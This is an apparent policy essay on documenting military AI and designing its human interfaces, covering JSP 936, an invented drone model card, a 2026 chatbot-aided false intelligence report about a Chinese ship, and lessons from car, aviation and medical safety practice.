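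JSP 936 comes closest to serving all three readers. In 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence described it as the principal framework for its safe and responsible adoption of AI. Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's AI ethical principles, according to the UK Defence Journal. The officers' report, *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025), is the department's account of its own progress, and appointing an officer does not prove that any particular system has its records.

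The directive distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. They must define the operating context and communicate it to operators. A model for real-world use must come with the information people need to judge its risks, which should include its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Documents and images made with AI must be labelled as such. The ministry recommends, but does not require, that the person who owns the risk of a high-risk product have access to details of how the AI was developed and checked, that alternative sources be identified when AI advises an operator, and that an expert check the output when AI supports an important decision.

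Part 1 of *JSP 936* prescribes no standard card. Part 2 contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but it is not currently available to the public, according to a training site built with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Suppliers have to ask a contact in the ministry or the laboratory for it. The law firm Burges Salmon describes further ministry guidance aligned with the directive, although the legal and ethical part was still being developed when the firm wrote.

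### A one-page card for a drone

If an army bought a drone like the one in the European Defence Agency's scenario, a one-page card for it might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Following one armoured vehicle that the operator has chosen, and steering into it |
| Do not use | To search for targets, or with friendly vehicles within 2 km of the target. The software cannot tell friend from foe |
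| Tests | 360 runs on one open range, against vehicles moving at up to 40 km/h |
| Clear daylight, vehicle below 20 km/h | 200 runs: tracker lost the vehicle in 6 (3%) and moved to another in 1 (0.5%) |
| Clear daylight, vehicle at 20 to 40 km/h | 100 runs: lost it in 9 (9%), moved to another in 2 (2%) |
| Dust hiding part of the vehicle | 40 runs: lost it in 12 (30%), moved to another in 4 (10%) |
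| Rain | 20 runs: lost it in 3 (15%), moved to another in none |
| Dusk, night, smoke, built-up areas | Not tested. Do not use |
| If the link fails | The drone continues towards the chosen vehicle. You cannot call it off |
| If the tracker loses the vehicle | The drone searches for the same vehicle for 3 seconds, then flies to the disposal point set before launch and disarms |
| If both happen | As above, but you will see neither the search nor the disposal |
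| Software | Version 4.2. If the start-up screen shows another number, this card does not apply |
| Expiry | 90 days after issue, or at any change of software, camera or theatre, whichever comes first |

The tracker stayed on the right vehicle in 323 of the 360 runs (90%), but in only 24 of 40 runs in dust (60%). The overall figure depends on the mix of runs as well as on the drone. If the testers had flown half their runs in dust and half against slow vehicles in clear daylight, they would have reported about 78% for the same drone.

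A commander can plan with the separate figures. If he sends ten drones into dust, he should expect about six to stay on their targets, three to lose them and one to switch to a vehicle nobody chose. The chance that at least one of the ten will switch is about 65%. If his own vehicles are near the edge of the permitted area, he might wait for the dust to settle. The estimate is rough, because four errors in 40 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 24%.

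The zero for rain needs even more care. If the tracker's true rate of switching to another vehicle in rain were 14%, a series of 20 runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no such error. An operator who reads "none" as "never" would trust the drone more in rain than in dust, based on half as many runs. The card therefore gives the number of runs beside every percentage.

The entry on a lost vehicle describes the intended design, in which the drone never chooses another vehicle. In tests, however, it moved to another vehicle seven times. The software had misidentified the other vehicle as its target, so it did not register a loss. The search and the disposal point do not protect against this error, so the operator needs both the design and the test results.

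A generic model card for the same tracker might give its intended use as "following vehicles in aerial video", report 90% accuracy and warn that performance may fall in poor visibility. Even if all of this were accurate, the card would not cover what the drone does when the picture or the link disappears, because the model only finds the vehicle in the picture and the flight software decides the rest. An army could install the same model, with the same model card, on three kinds of drone that each behave differently after losing contact.

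Mitchell and colleagues' format has room for results by condition, so a careful author could include the figures for dust. But the answer to the operator's question about a lost link belongs in a document about the whole drone. JSP 936 supports this broader documentation, because it treats AI as always operating within a wider system and requires developers to demonstrate safe behaviour when the AI receives inputs outside the conditions it was designed for.

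The European Defence Agency working group includes known limitations in its definition of transparency. However, its suggested measures of transparency concern documents on architecture, algorithms and data sources; explanations of the AI's decisions; and analysis of bias. A supplier could do well on all of them and still leave out the disposal point. The group's measures of reliability are more useful for a card. They separate performance on familiar data, on slightly different data and on data unlike anything in training, and they include whether the system can recognise the last kind. If a drone could recognise dusk as unfamiliar and warn its operator, she would have less need to remember the card.

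### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen reported on 18 September, citing anonymous sources, that the claim was false and that AI had helped to produce it (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

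Ynetnews summarizes what they told CNN. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied information about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding in the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

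The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The accounts differ on how many sources confirmed each detail. Ynetnews cites four sources for the claim that armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship and aircraft were in the air. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four sources for the military's move towards an interception, but only two for the armed personnel and the aircraft. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to its questions. The outline of the story therefore has some corroboration, but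 the claim that the incident "almost started a war" is one unnamed person's judgement.

TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew of the error before it circulated. The article's headline also reads "nuclear arms on board", but CNN's sources spoke of components. People, too, drop qualifications when they retell a story, which is one reason to attach qualifications firmly to the original.

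The second use of AI did as much damage as the first. An officer who saw the chatbot's raw answer would have known its source and might have asked to see the manifest. Once the answer was in the standard format, it looked like the reports he usually relied on, with no sign that it was different. Officials discovered the role of AI only when they looked again, so the report had evidently not made this clear.

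The US intelligence community's general directive on analysis, ICD 203, already requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and express their uncertainty. But an analyst who believes the chatbot may report high confidence, and a language model can produce the expected phrases without anyone having weighed the evidence. The British directive would also have required the report to disclose that AI had been used. According to Ynetnews, US officials said that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

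A useful notice might have read, "A chatbot identified the cargo from one line of the manifest. No cargo specialist has checked it. The original line is attached." A reader could then see which claim was weak and what to do about it. A bare "produced with AI assistance" is less helpful, and recipients will stop noticing it if nearly every report carries it. The notice could become that common, since TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, within five months.

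A general notice of human review can leave readers unsure what was checked. NOVA, which sells a defence training platform, published its *Statement of AI Ethics Assurance* (2026) to support the ministry's annual assurance under JSP 936. In a notice at the top, the company discloses that it wrote the document with its own AI product, names the underlying language model and states that a named person reviewed everything. It adds, "Human approval constitutes acceptance of accuracy". Readers learn whom to hold responsible, but not which statements the reviewer compared with evidence. The statement is the company's own, so it does not show that the ministry accepted it.

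In the ship incident, officials found the error in time, but only when the operation was about to start. A visible notice could have prompted a check when the report first arrived. It would not have guaranteed one, since officers expecting smuggled nuclear components might have accepted a weak claim that fitted their expectations. The incident can also reasonably be seen as an ordinary failure of analysis, because people misread manifests before chatbots existed and the analyst should have checked the line about the cargo.

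The hazard was well known by then. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified and commercially available material. The CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, said such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". Annotations help because readers can trace them to a source. The ship report combined open and secret material, so tracing its sources is harder for recipients without access to the secret material.

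Speed adds to the problem. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the head of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force says a tool his team built for World Cup security cut the time for a spot report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Those two times don't show whether the tool saved only typing time or also cut out checking details with a colleague, in which case the reports may have become less reliable.

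Two days after CNN's story, the Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing CNN, published *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). According to the article, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, sent a letter asking inspectors general to investigate the ship report and the strike on the school in Minab, and to make the results more public than usual. An investigation with access to the analyst's records could establish what information the ship report gave its readers about its origin.

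### Why documents go missing or out of date

Software now changes much faster than the procedures for documenting it. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technical specialists working beside staff at US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of applications during the Iran war. The GenAI Task Force built another tool with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division in a tent at Fort Campbell. Users who sit next to the developer can ask how a tool works and may not miss a manual, but soldiers who inherit the tool after the developer leaves will need one.

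JSP 936 requires testers to check old behaviour as well as new after an update, because retraining can make a model fail at tasks it used to do correctly. Suppose the maker of the invented drone issues an update every four weeks and a full retest takes six weeks. The version being tested will be out of date before the testers finish. The army can hold the new software back until its card is ready, or fly with a version that no card describes. Holding it back is also risky if the enemy has just changed its jamming, because the old software may not cope with the change.

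Yearly review suits ordinary paperwork but not documents about an AI system. NOVA (2026) dates its compliance record March 2026 and sets the next review for March 2027. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) estimates that AI models' capabilities double every four months, which would mean three doublings between reviews. A product doesn't necessarily change as the field advances, but one that runs on another company's language model may change whenever that company replaces the model. The drone card therefore expires when the software changes as well as on a set date.

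The operator's need for information also conflicts with secrecy. An enemy who learned that dust makes the tracker fail in 40% of runs would know to drive on dirt roads, so the army has the most reason to classify the line its operator needs most. Under JSP 936, a model must be classified at least as highly as its training data, and possibly higher because of what the combined data could reveal. Garrett Lee, a vice-president at the software company Broadcom, says in MeriTalk that an AI system can combine harmless maintenance and supply records into an assessment of which units are vulnerable. A card that collects a drone's weaknesses on one page could become sensitive in the same way.

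When staff cannot disclose everything, the British directive calls for "alternative strategies" to achieve sufficient understanding. The army could give the drone's operator a rule, "do not use in dust", and keep the percentages at headquarters. She would then know the rule but not how much she would risk by breaking it in an emergency.

Suppliers also keep secrets. Mulchandani told reporters that Osiris used several commercial models, but he would not name the companies behind them. The directive requires suppliers to assure and document the origin of all data used in training and testing. A small company that builds on a commercial language model can hardly do this, since the model's developer may not disclose its training data. For such third-party software, the directive instead requires "compelling arguments" that the software does not undermine confidence in the product. Buyers have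 the most leverage before they sign, and the ministry recommends that contracts cover access to data and algorithms as well as the finished model.

An accurate document can become wrong when the system is used somewhere new. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, based on an interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another. Boardman told the Seoul session that systems must be retested when their context of use changes, possibly quickly and in theatre. JSP 936 requires staff who buy a civilian autonomous system to identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for and to test it accordingly. These steps help an operator only if someone updates her card, and the people who redeploy a unit are rarely the people who wrote the card.

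### Do people read them?

The evidence is mostly indirect, and some of it comes from civilian software. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed more than 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Card writers filled in the training section most consistently and were much more likely to leave out limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 models with little or no documentation, and downloads of those models rose somewhat afterward. Developers evidently notice a card, but the downloads don't show whether anyone read the limitations or respected them.

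The military record gives reasons for doubt. The US Army abandoned its own limits on Patriot's automatic mode. Manson says operators increasingly click "accept" without seeing what the machine is showing them or why. In the Minab case, according to Report's summary of earlier CNN coverage, US commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If this second-hand account is right, somebody recognised the central weakness and reported it before the strike, but the warning had no effect.

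These cases concern instructions and warnings in general, not AI cards, and successes rarely make the news. Still, the failures suggest that a document works better when it is tied to a decision. For example, the drone's start-up screen could keep the autonomous mode locked until the operator confirms that her card matches the software version, and a strike form could require the date of the newest image.

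The Army built its recruiters a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that answers questions about waivers from approved procedures. Recruiters can use it instead of searching manuals or asking senior colleagues. An operator might well use a similar assistant for her drone's documents, but errors would be more serious because a wrong answer about the disposal point could kill someone rather than just delay an applicant. The assistant would have to show the original line from the manual, and she would need a paper card for when she has no connection.

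Operators can also learn about a system through training. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a card from the same British training site, describes the researchers Heather Roff and David Danks's argument that military purchasing and training give operators too little understanding of adaptive weapons. The card presents JSP 936 as part of the answer, because the directive requires qualified staff who understand a system's limits. The directive is more cautious, since no competency profiles existed for AI-specific roles when the ministry published it. Instructors therefore had no common standard for what an operator should know.

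An army could test at little cost whether a card helps. It could give half of a group of trained operators the one-page card and the other half the usual manual. A week later, it could put them all in a simulator where dust rises during the approach. The instructors would count how many in each group switch on the autonomous mode and how many can say what the drone will do if it loses the vehicle.

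## Which commercial methods carry over to defence, and which do not?

Civilian researchers devised the model card, and the makers of military drones could borrow much more from civilian industry. Carmakers have alerts that bring a driver's attention back to the road. Airlines train crews to challenge each other's mistakes, and medical manufacturers test whether nurses can set a pump correctly. Software companies have made the chat window familiar to almost everyone. Borrowing these methods costs less than starting again, and some have decades of evidence behind them. But that evidence comes from places where designers could rely on conditions that often don't hold in war.

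| Condition | Why commercial methods depend on it | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| A known operating envelope | Testers can cover most of what users will meet | Holds in a depot or at a fixed radar site; fails when a unit moves to a new theatre |
| No intelligent opponent | Failures happen by chance, so past rates predict future ones | Fails wherever an enemy can observe the system and adapt |
| A working data link | People can watch, correct and update the system | Usually holds at headquarters; fails under jamming or radio silence |
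| Plentiful field data | Makers discover rare faults in everyday use | Holds for maintenance and supply; fails for combat |
| One main task per user | The system can assume where the user should be looking | Holds at some consoles; fails for a soldier who also navigates and watches the sky |
| Time to hand back control | The person can work out what is happening before acting | Holds in planning; fails in missile defence and a drone's final approach |
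| Open incident reports | Each maker and crew learns from the others' failures | Holds partly within a service; secrecy restricts it between units, allies and suppliers |

Every condition except the absence of an opponent holds somewhere in the armed forces, and an opponent matters little in a warehouse far from the front. An automated truck in a fenced depot meets nearly all seven conditions, while the fictional drone on its final approach meets almost none. Similarly, *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018) recommended that the UK Ministry of Defence use AI early in logistics and maintenance, where the ministry resembles any other large organisation. For combat, it listed problems that researchers had yet to solve, including deliberate deception, sparse data and a contested radio spectrum. Those are features of war that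 better software does not remove, even though AI has improved enormously since 2018.

### An operating envelope that the enemy can change

Airliner designers know a great deal about the conditions in which their aircraft will fly. The European Defence Agency explains that national and international rules govern flight paths and responses to particular situations, weather and traffic stay within known limits, and regulators announce changes well in advance. The conditions a military system faces can change during an operation, because an enemy may hide or disguise its forces to mislead the system.

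The contrast with defence is weaker for cars than for airliners, which are the most favourable civilian case. In *Automotive and defence can learn from each other*, the safety engineer Helen Monkhouse describes an almost infinite range of road layouts, weather and traffic, so even a diligent test programme will miss some combinations. Unlike cars, though, military systems face an enemy who, after finding a weakness such as the invented tracker's trouble with dust, will use it again.

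Armies also have fewer chances to discover such weaknesses. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) points out that commercial AI can learn constantly from real examples, whereas contact with an enemy is sporadic and yields little data. Pearson and colleagues add that some older contracts give the ministry no access to data from its own equipment, and that a sensor that transmits its readings can reveal a unit's position.

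The European Defence Agency proposes relying more on runtime assurance, which means monitoring the system while it operates and triggering a planned response when it leaves its limits. The response might be an alert, a switch to a backup or a reduced set of functions. Civilian engineers use the same technique, so it carries over, but in defence it has to make up for more of what testers could not examine beforehand, and an enemy may learn to trigger the response. It also creates work for interface designers, because each automatic response changes what the machine will do next, and an operator who doesn't know it has happened will have the wrong idea of how the machine will behave.

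The agency is less worried about deception than its own comparison suggests. It calls tricks such as painting tanks pink a very remote concern, because ground vehicles still struggle with basics like crossing natural terrain without GPS. Working on those basics first is sensible for an engineering team, but it offers a commander little reassurance, since camouflage is cheap and an enemy can try it long before the vehicle can drive well.

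### Cars

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. At Level 4 the car must reach safety by itself in the conditions it was designed for.

The levels are useful because they define who must monitor the system, but a driver can lose track of which one applies. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes studies that found a particular danger between partial and high automation, where drivers crash when they believe the car is more automated than it is at that moment. The tactical director in the Patriot shootdown of the F-18 made the opposite mistake,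 because his batteries were in a more automatic mode than he realised or remembered. Both drivers and military operators need to see what they and the system are each responsible for at that moment, which a published automation level doesn't show.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, alerts were associated with take-over times about 65% shorter, and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view, with times about 15% shorter. These findings should carry over to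 defence with little change, because soldiers hear sounds, feel vibrations and need practice just as drivers do. Designers would mostly have to check that a soldier can hear the sound over an engine or feel the vibration through a glove.

The measured takeover times are easier to misuse. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious action, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Across the studies in Zhang's analysis, the average was 2.72 seconds, and study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In data from four manufacturers, drivers on real roads averaged 1.14 seconds. Most studies also find a long tail of slow drivers, and one study of non-urgent handovers recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

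Puscas reports that Patriot crews had ten seconds to veto an engagement. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to first touch the brake, but that measures only when they began to respond, so it doesn't show that ten seconds was enough for a Patriot crew to decide whether a radar track was a missile or a friendly aircraft.

Even on a road, the danger continues after the handover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and analyses 6,206 in which the driver was simply keeping a lane or following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. Where the driver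 braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover. Some of this is unavoidable, since drivers tend to step in when a gap is already shrinking and brakes take time to work, so the figures don't show that the driver made things worse.

In the same recordings, drivers acted before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. They could do so because they saw the road for themselves. Many military supervisors lack that direct view, including drone operators, who see only what the data link transmits.

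Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time allowance for taking control suits every driver. They propose that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The buffer should not be too large, because drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm. An army could use this rule for a supply truck with a driver aboard. The rule fails in air defence, because the missile's flight time determines how long the operator has.

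Driver monitoring needs more rework. Cameras in a car can check whether the driver is looking at the road, and an industry expert told Puscas that cars will need more information about their drivers as they take over more of the driving. A car's monitor can treat a glance away as inattention because driving is the main task, but a drone operator may be right to look up if an enemy drone is overhead. A car can also slow down and stop if its driver fails to respond. An air-defence battery can wake a sleeping operator or call someone else, but it cannot delay the incoming missile.

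### A takeover request for a jammed drone

If a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) detects a closed lane 300 metres ahead, it will reach the closure in ten seconds. A driver who responds in the average 2.72 seconds will have travelled about 82 metres, leaving 218 to brake or change lanes. If nobody responds, the car brakes. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to bring itself to a stop.

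The same design could be used on a drone that flies at 25 metres per second towards an armoured carrier, with jamming that cuts the link within 400 metres of the target. (The drone's figures are invented.) At 550 metres, six seconds before the link will fail, the software detects the weakening signal and prompts the operator to take over. She responds in three seconds and flies by hand for another three, covering 75 metres, before she loses the picture with 400 metres to go.

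In a car, a takeover request gives control to a driver who can carry on when the automation reaches its limit, and the alert travels along a wire that nobody is jamming. When a drone's link is failing, the same request gives control to an operator who is about to lose it, and only the drone can carry on. If the link fails suddenly instead of gradually, the request never arrives.

A better design would ask for a decision instead of a takeover, and ask earlier:

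decision distance = distance at which the link fails + speed × time that slow operators need

If slow operators need ten seconds, the drone must prompt the operator at 400 + 25 × 10 = 650 metres. She can then say "continue" or "abort" while she still has a picture. But the drone needs 26 seconds to cover 650 metres, and a carrier moving at 20 km/h could travel about 144 metres in that time. She therefore has to judge whether friendly troops or civilians could be within that distance of the carrier, as well as whether they are beside it now.

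The designer still has to choose what the system does if the operator doesn't answer a request. For a car, stopping is reasonably safe. A drone that aborts whenever it gets no answer lets the enemy defeat it by jamming from further away, while one that continues may attack even though its operator had doubts. Commanders could make this choice before each launch, and choose "abort" near their own side. The enemy can also switch a jammer on and off to trigger repeated requests, until operators dismiss them as they would any frequent false alarm.

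The advice about people from car research carries over to defence. Designers should signal a handover with sound or vibration, have operators rehearse it, and plan for slow responses. But military systems need a new design for who hands control to whom, when the request comes, and what happens by default.

### Aviation

The civil aviation method that carries over best to defence is crew resource management, which trains crews to work together through leadership, decision-making and speaking up. Airlines adopted it after investigations of two accidents found failures of teamwork and communication. The first was the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, the worst accident in civil aviation, and the second was a United Airlines crash in 1978. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air-traffic organisation Eurocontrol, describes how the training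 spread to control towers and ships. Military crews need the same skills, and the drone operator's teammate used them when he warned her about the other operator's lost drone.

Adding software to the crew complicates this training. A first officer can hear uncertainty in a captain's voice and ask what is wrong, but software may present guesses and certainties in the same way. Crews would have to practise questioning the software and know who makes the final decision if two of them disagree about its advice.

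The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed six levels for such software. The table pairs them with military examples that are not EASA's.

| EASA level | Relationship between person and AI | Possible military counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI supports the person with information | Software highlights vehicles in a video |
| 1B | It acts as a cognitive assistant | It recommends which vehicle to attack first |
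| 2A | It completes tasks that the person gives it | The drone follows the vehicle its operator confirmed |
| 2B | It shares a goal, takes initiative and can negotiate | Several drones propose a new division of targets |
| 3A | It runs the operation, and the person can intervene | Patriot in automatic mode |
| 3B | It runs the operation, and the person cannot intervene | The drone after its link has failed |

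A civil regulator can expect a cockpit assistant to stay at its level on the scale because the pilot sits beside it, but jamming can instantly move a drone from 2A to 3B. Although the scale is still useful as a vocabulary, an army would have to approve each weapon for the highest level it can reach, including by accident. Civil engineers also have trouble classifying systems. The Eurocontrol paper puts an assistant for airport controllers at 2A because it gives advice. However, if the controller does nothing for a short time, the assistant carries out its own suggestion, which leaves the controller on the loop.

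The paper also sets out 165 human-factors requirements and applies them to three prototypes. One helps a pilot flying alone recover from being startled, for example by lightning. A startle can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. Sensors track the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin, and the software compares where the pilot is looking with where the pilot should look under the emergency procedure. It then highlights the right instrument. In two sets of simulations, it helped airline pilots recover their awareness and control.

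Soldiers get startled too, but the assistant depends on having a procedure for the event. Pilots have a correct instrument to check after a lightning strike, but soldiers may have several reasonable places to look after an ambush, and software that directs everyone's eyes to one of them could help the attacker. Pilots also worry that such measurements might affect their medical licences, and soldiers could have similar fears about their careers. The design teams accepted the 165 requirements and used them to improve their prototypes, which is encouraging but doesn't yet show that crews make fewer mistakes.

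Confidential reporting may be the commercial method that defence needs most, but it may also be the hardest to copy. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. With a few exceptions, they get immunity from prosecution, and the whole industry learns what is going wrong in the cockpit. The system relies on the principle that people report more when reporting is safe, though it would need new categories for errors involving AI.

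An army can promise a drone operator that it won't punish her for reporting that she confused two modes. The US Air Force already keeps safety investigations separate from legal ones. But publishing the reports could help the enemy as much as publishing the drone's card would. A service could instead describe the pattern of errors and withhold the place, the unit and the software version, though a supplier or an ally may need those details to fix the fault. Immunity is also limited in a way that airlines rarely face, because no commander can promise that a report will end the matter if an attack may have been a war crime. And an operator whose picture cut out before impact may not know there is anything to report, so the army needs recordings as well as voluntary reports.

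### Medicine

Several defence rules require an interface that people can understand but leave each programme to decide what counts as proof. Medical regulators have worked out a method for showing this, which the US Food and Drug Administration set out in its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*.

The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. It runs small trials while the design can still change. Then it tests the finished interface with representative users in realistic conditions, normally with at least 15 people from each user group, such as nurses and patients. Participants get the same training as real users, and some time to forget part of it. Observers record mistakes and near misses, and ask each participant what happened. The guidance sets no general pass mark. If someone makes a dangerous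 mistake, the manufacturer has to find the cause and either remove it or justify the remaining risk.

This last step is worth copying in defence, because an assessor does not need a universal pass mark if she can ask why each serious error happened and why the design still permits it.

Most of the trial procedure carries over unchanged. For the drone, the critical tasks include checking the mode, confirming the vehicle, noticing that the tracker has lost it, and choosing where to switch on the autonomous function. The conditions need rework. Like a nurse, the drone operator may be tired and interrupted, but she may also be cold, wearing goggles and listening for an aircraft that is searching for her. A nurse may forget part of a lesson over a lunch break, but a reservist might need to remember hers for months. The army would also have to repeat the affected parts of the trial after an update.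 A trial with 15 people will usually expose a common slip but can easily miss a rare one.

Two parts of the medical system carry over to defence even less well. Its trials do not include an adversary, because nobody is trying to trick the nurse into pressing the wrong button. Its regulator is independent of both the manufacturer and the hospital, whereas a defence ministry often writes the requirement, pays for the weapon, approves it and uses it, all under pressure to deliver it soon. The ministry could copy the trial protocol in a week, but it would need a separate authority to make approval independent.

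### Office software and chatbots

The international standard that Puscas quotes defines usability as how well specified users can achieve specified goals in a specified context. The fact that office workers find a chat window easy to use therefore does not show that a watch officer could use it well at night.

Some military software needs only ordinary human factors work. Clear type, good search, consistent menus and an undo button help military clerks as much as civilian ones. For recruiting, stores and maintenance planning, the commercial product may be close to what the military needs.

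Commercial tools that will travel with a unit need rework. Pearson and colleagues warned that commercial products depend on a quality of communication that contested operations lack. A chatbot on a distant server stops working when the link fails. A copy on a local computer keeps answering, but its data gets older, so the screen has to show the data's date beside each answer.

A chat interface fails when decisions are fast or irreversible. An office worker can reread a draft, ask a colleague and recall a message, but a commander can't undo a strike. A chatbot also responds only when its user types something. If friendly troops enter a target area while an officer is reading an answer about fuel, the chat window won't alert him, whereas a conventional command display would show the troops on a map.

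Commercial chatbots are attractive partly because they are familiar, but that familiarity also contributes to the problem. Puscas notes that people carry habits from an old interface to a new one, and that trainers find this a common difficulty. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has practised accepting a fluent answer when little is at stake. The false report about the Chinese ship began with asking a chatbot a question and having AI tidy the result, habits that would be harmless in most offices. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to change the interface before an intelligence office starts using a chatbot. For example, the export button could stay locked until the user has opened the source for each claim.

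### The gap between two bodies of law

The European Union has written some of these commercial practices into its AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. Other articles require technical documentation, automatic records and instructions for users.

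The EU AI Act does not cover AI that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU lawmakers reasoned that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is the more suitable framework for weapons. A company that sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to border police can therefore have duties under the Act because of the civilian sale. A military system that a government lends for civilian work can also come under the Act, and the European Defence Agency lists having to comply with both civilian and military rules among the issues its members must face.

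Even the civilian duties are not yet in force. The European Defence Agency expected them to take effect in August 2026 and warned that the technical standards behind them were late. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The agency's list of 56 standards for trustworthy defence AI includes ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars. The agency files none of them under human factors, although several cover explainability or transparency.

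The law of armed conflict applies to every military use, but it sets different requirements. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether a new weapon would be illegal.

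No car or aviation standard covers these duties, because such standards treat harm as the result of a malfunction. Under ISO 26262, engineers look for faults that could make a car injure someone. A drone that accurately hits the vehicle it selected has no such fault, even if the vehicle was an ambulance. A manufacturer could therefore meet every commercial safety standard and still supply a weapon that its operator cannot use lawfully.

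The law of armed conflict contains no interface requirements. It requires a commander to take feasible precautions but does not specify what his screen must show or how much time he must have. States have discussed this for years in a UN group of experts, whose reports Puscas reprints. In 2021 the group reported that states should commit to human involvement sufficient for human judgement and control, which might include limits on targets, duration, area and scale, or the ability to intervene. The group's chairperson had noted in an earlier summary that requiring every weapon to be capable of deactivation could go beyond what states require of weapons already in service.

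National policies such as JSP 936 and Directive 3000.09 fill part of the gap. A government could fill more of it by voluntarily applying Article 14 of the AI Act to its own forces, except where nobody can intervene. For each exception, it would have to state in writing which preset limits replace the stop button.

### How large is the difference?

Commercial practice is less settled than this comparison may suggest. Researchers disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, whereas the review of 51 studies associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers. After airlines replaced dials with computer screens, automation contributed to a series of accidents. An army would wait a long time for industry to finish its research, but if it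 copies a method too early, it will copy industry's mistakes as well.

Some commercial designers also have opponents. Banks and software companies face intelligent attackers daily, and algorithms now carry out most high-frequency trading, where each firm tries to outwit the others in milliseconds. Balis and O'Neill recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when an American share index fell nearly 1,000 points in 20 minutes. Defence may have more to learn from these industries than from carmakers, although they have remedies that weapons lack. An exchange, for example, can halt trading and cancel some trades.

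Monkhouse makes the best case that armies face an easier problem than carmakers. People can buy a partly automated car and drive it with no significant training, while military crews train extensively. She also thinks a military vehicle's surroundings are typically simpler than a city full of cyclists and pedestrians. Balis and O'Neill disagree, and think driving is technically simpler than operating on a modern battlefield. Each view is right about some places. A convoy on an empty desert road has less to recognise than a taxi in London, but a vehicle in a contested town has to handle everything the taxi does while under fire.

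Training is the more important advantage, and some evidence supports it. Drivers who had been through one takeover responded faster to the next. An army can order its crews to rehearse a takeover every month, which no carmaker can do. It can also select people who are good at the task and give them doctrine that specifies who decides. Exercises can recreate emergencies that a motorist may meet once in a lifetime.

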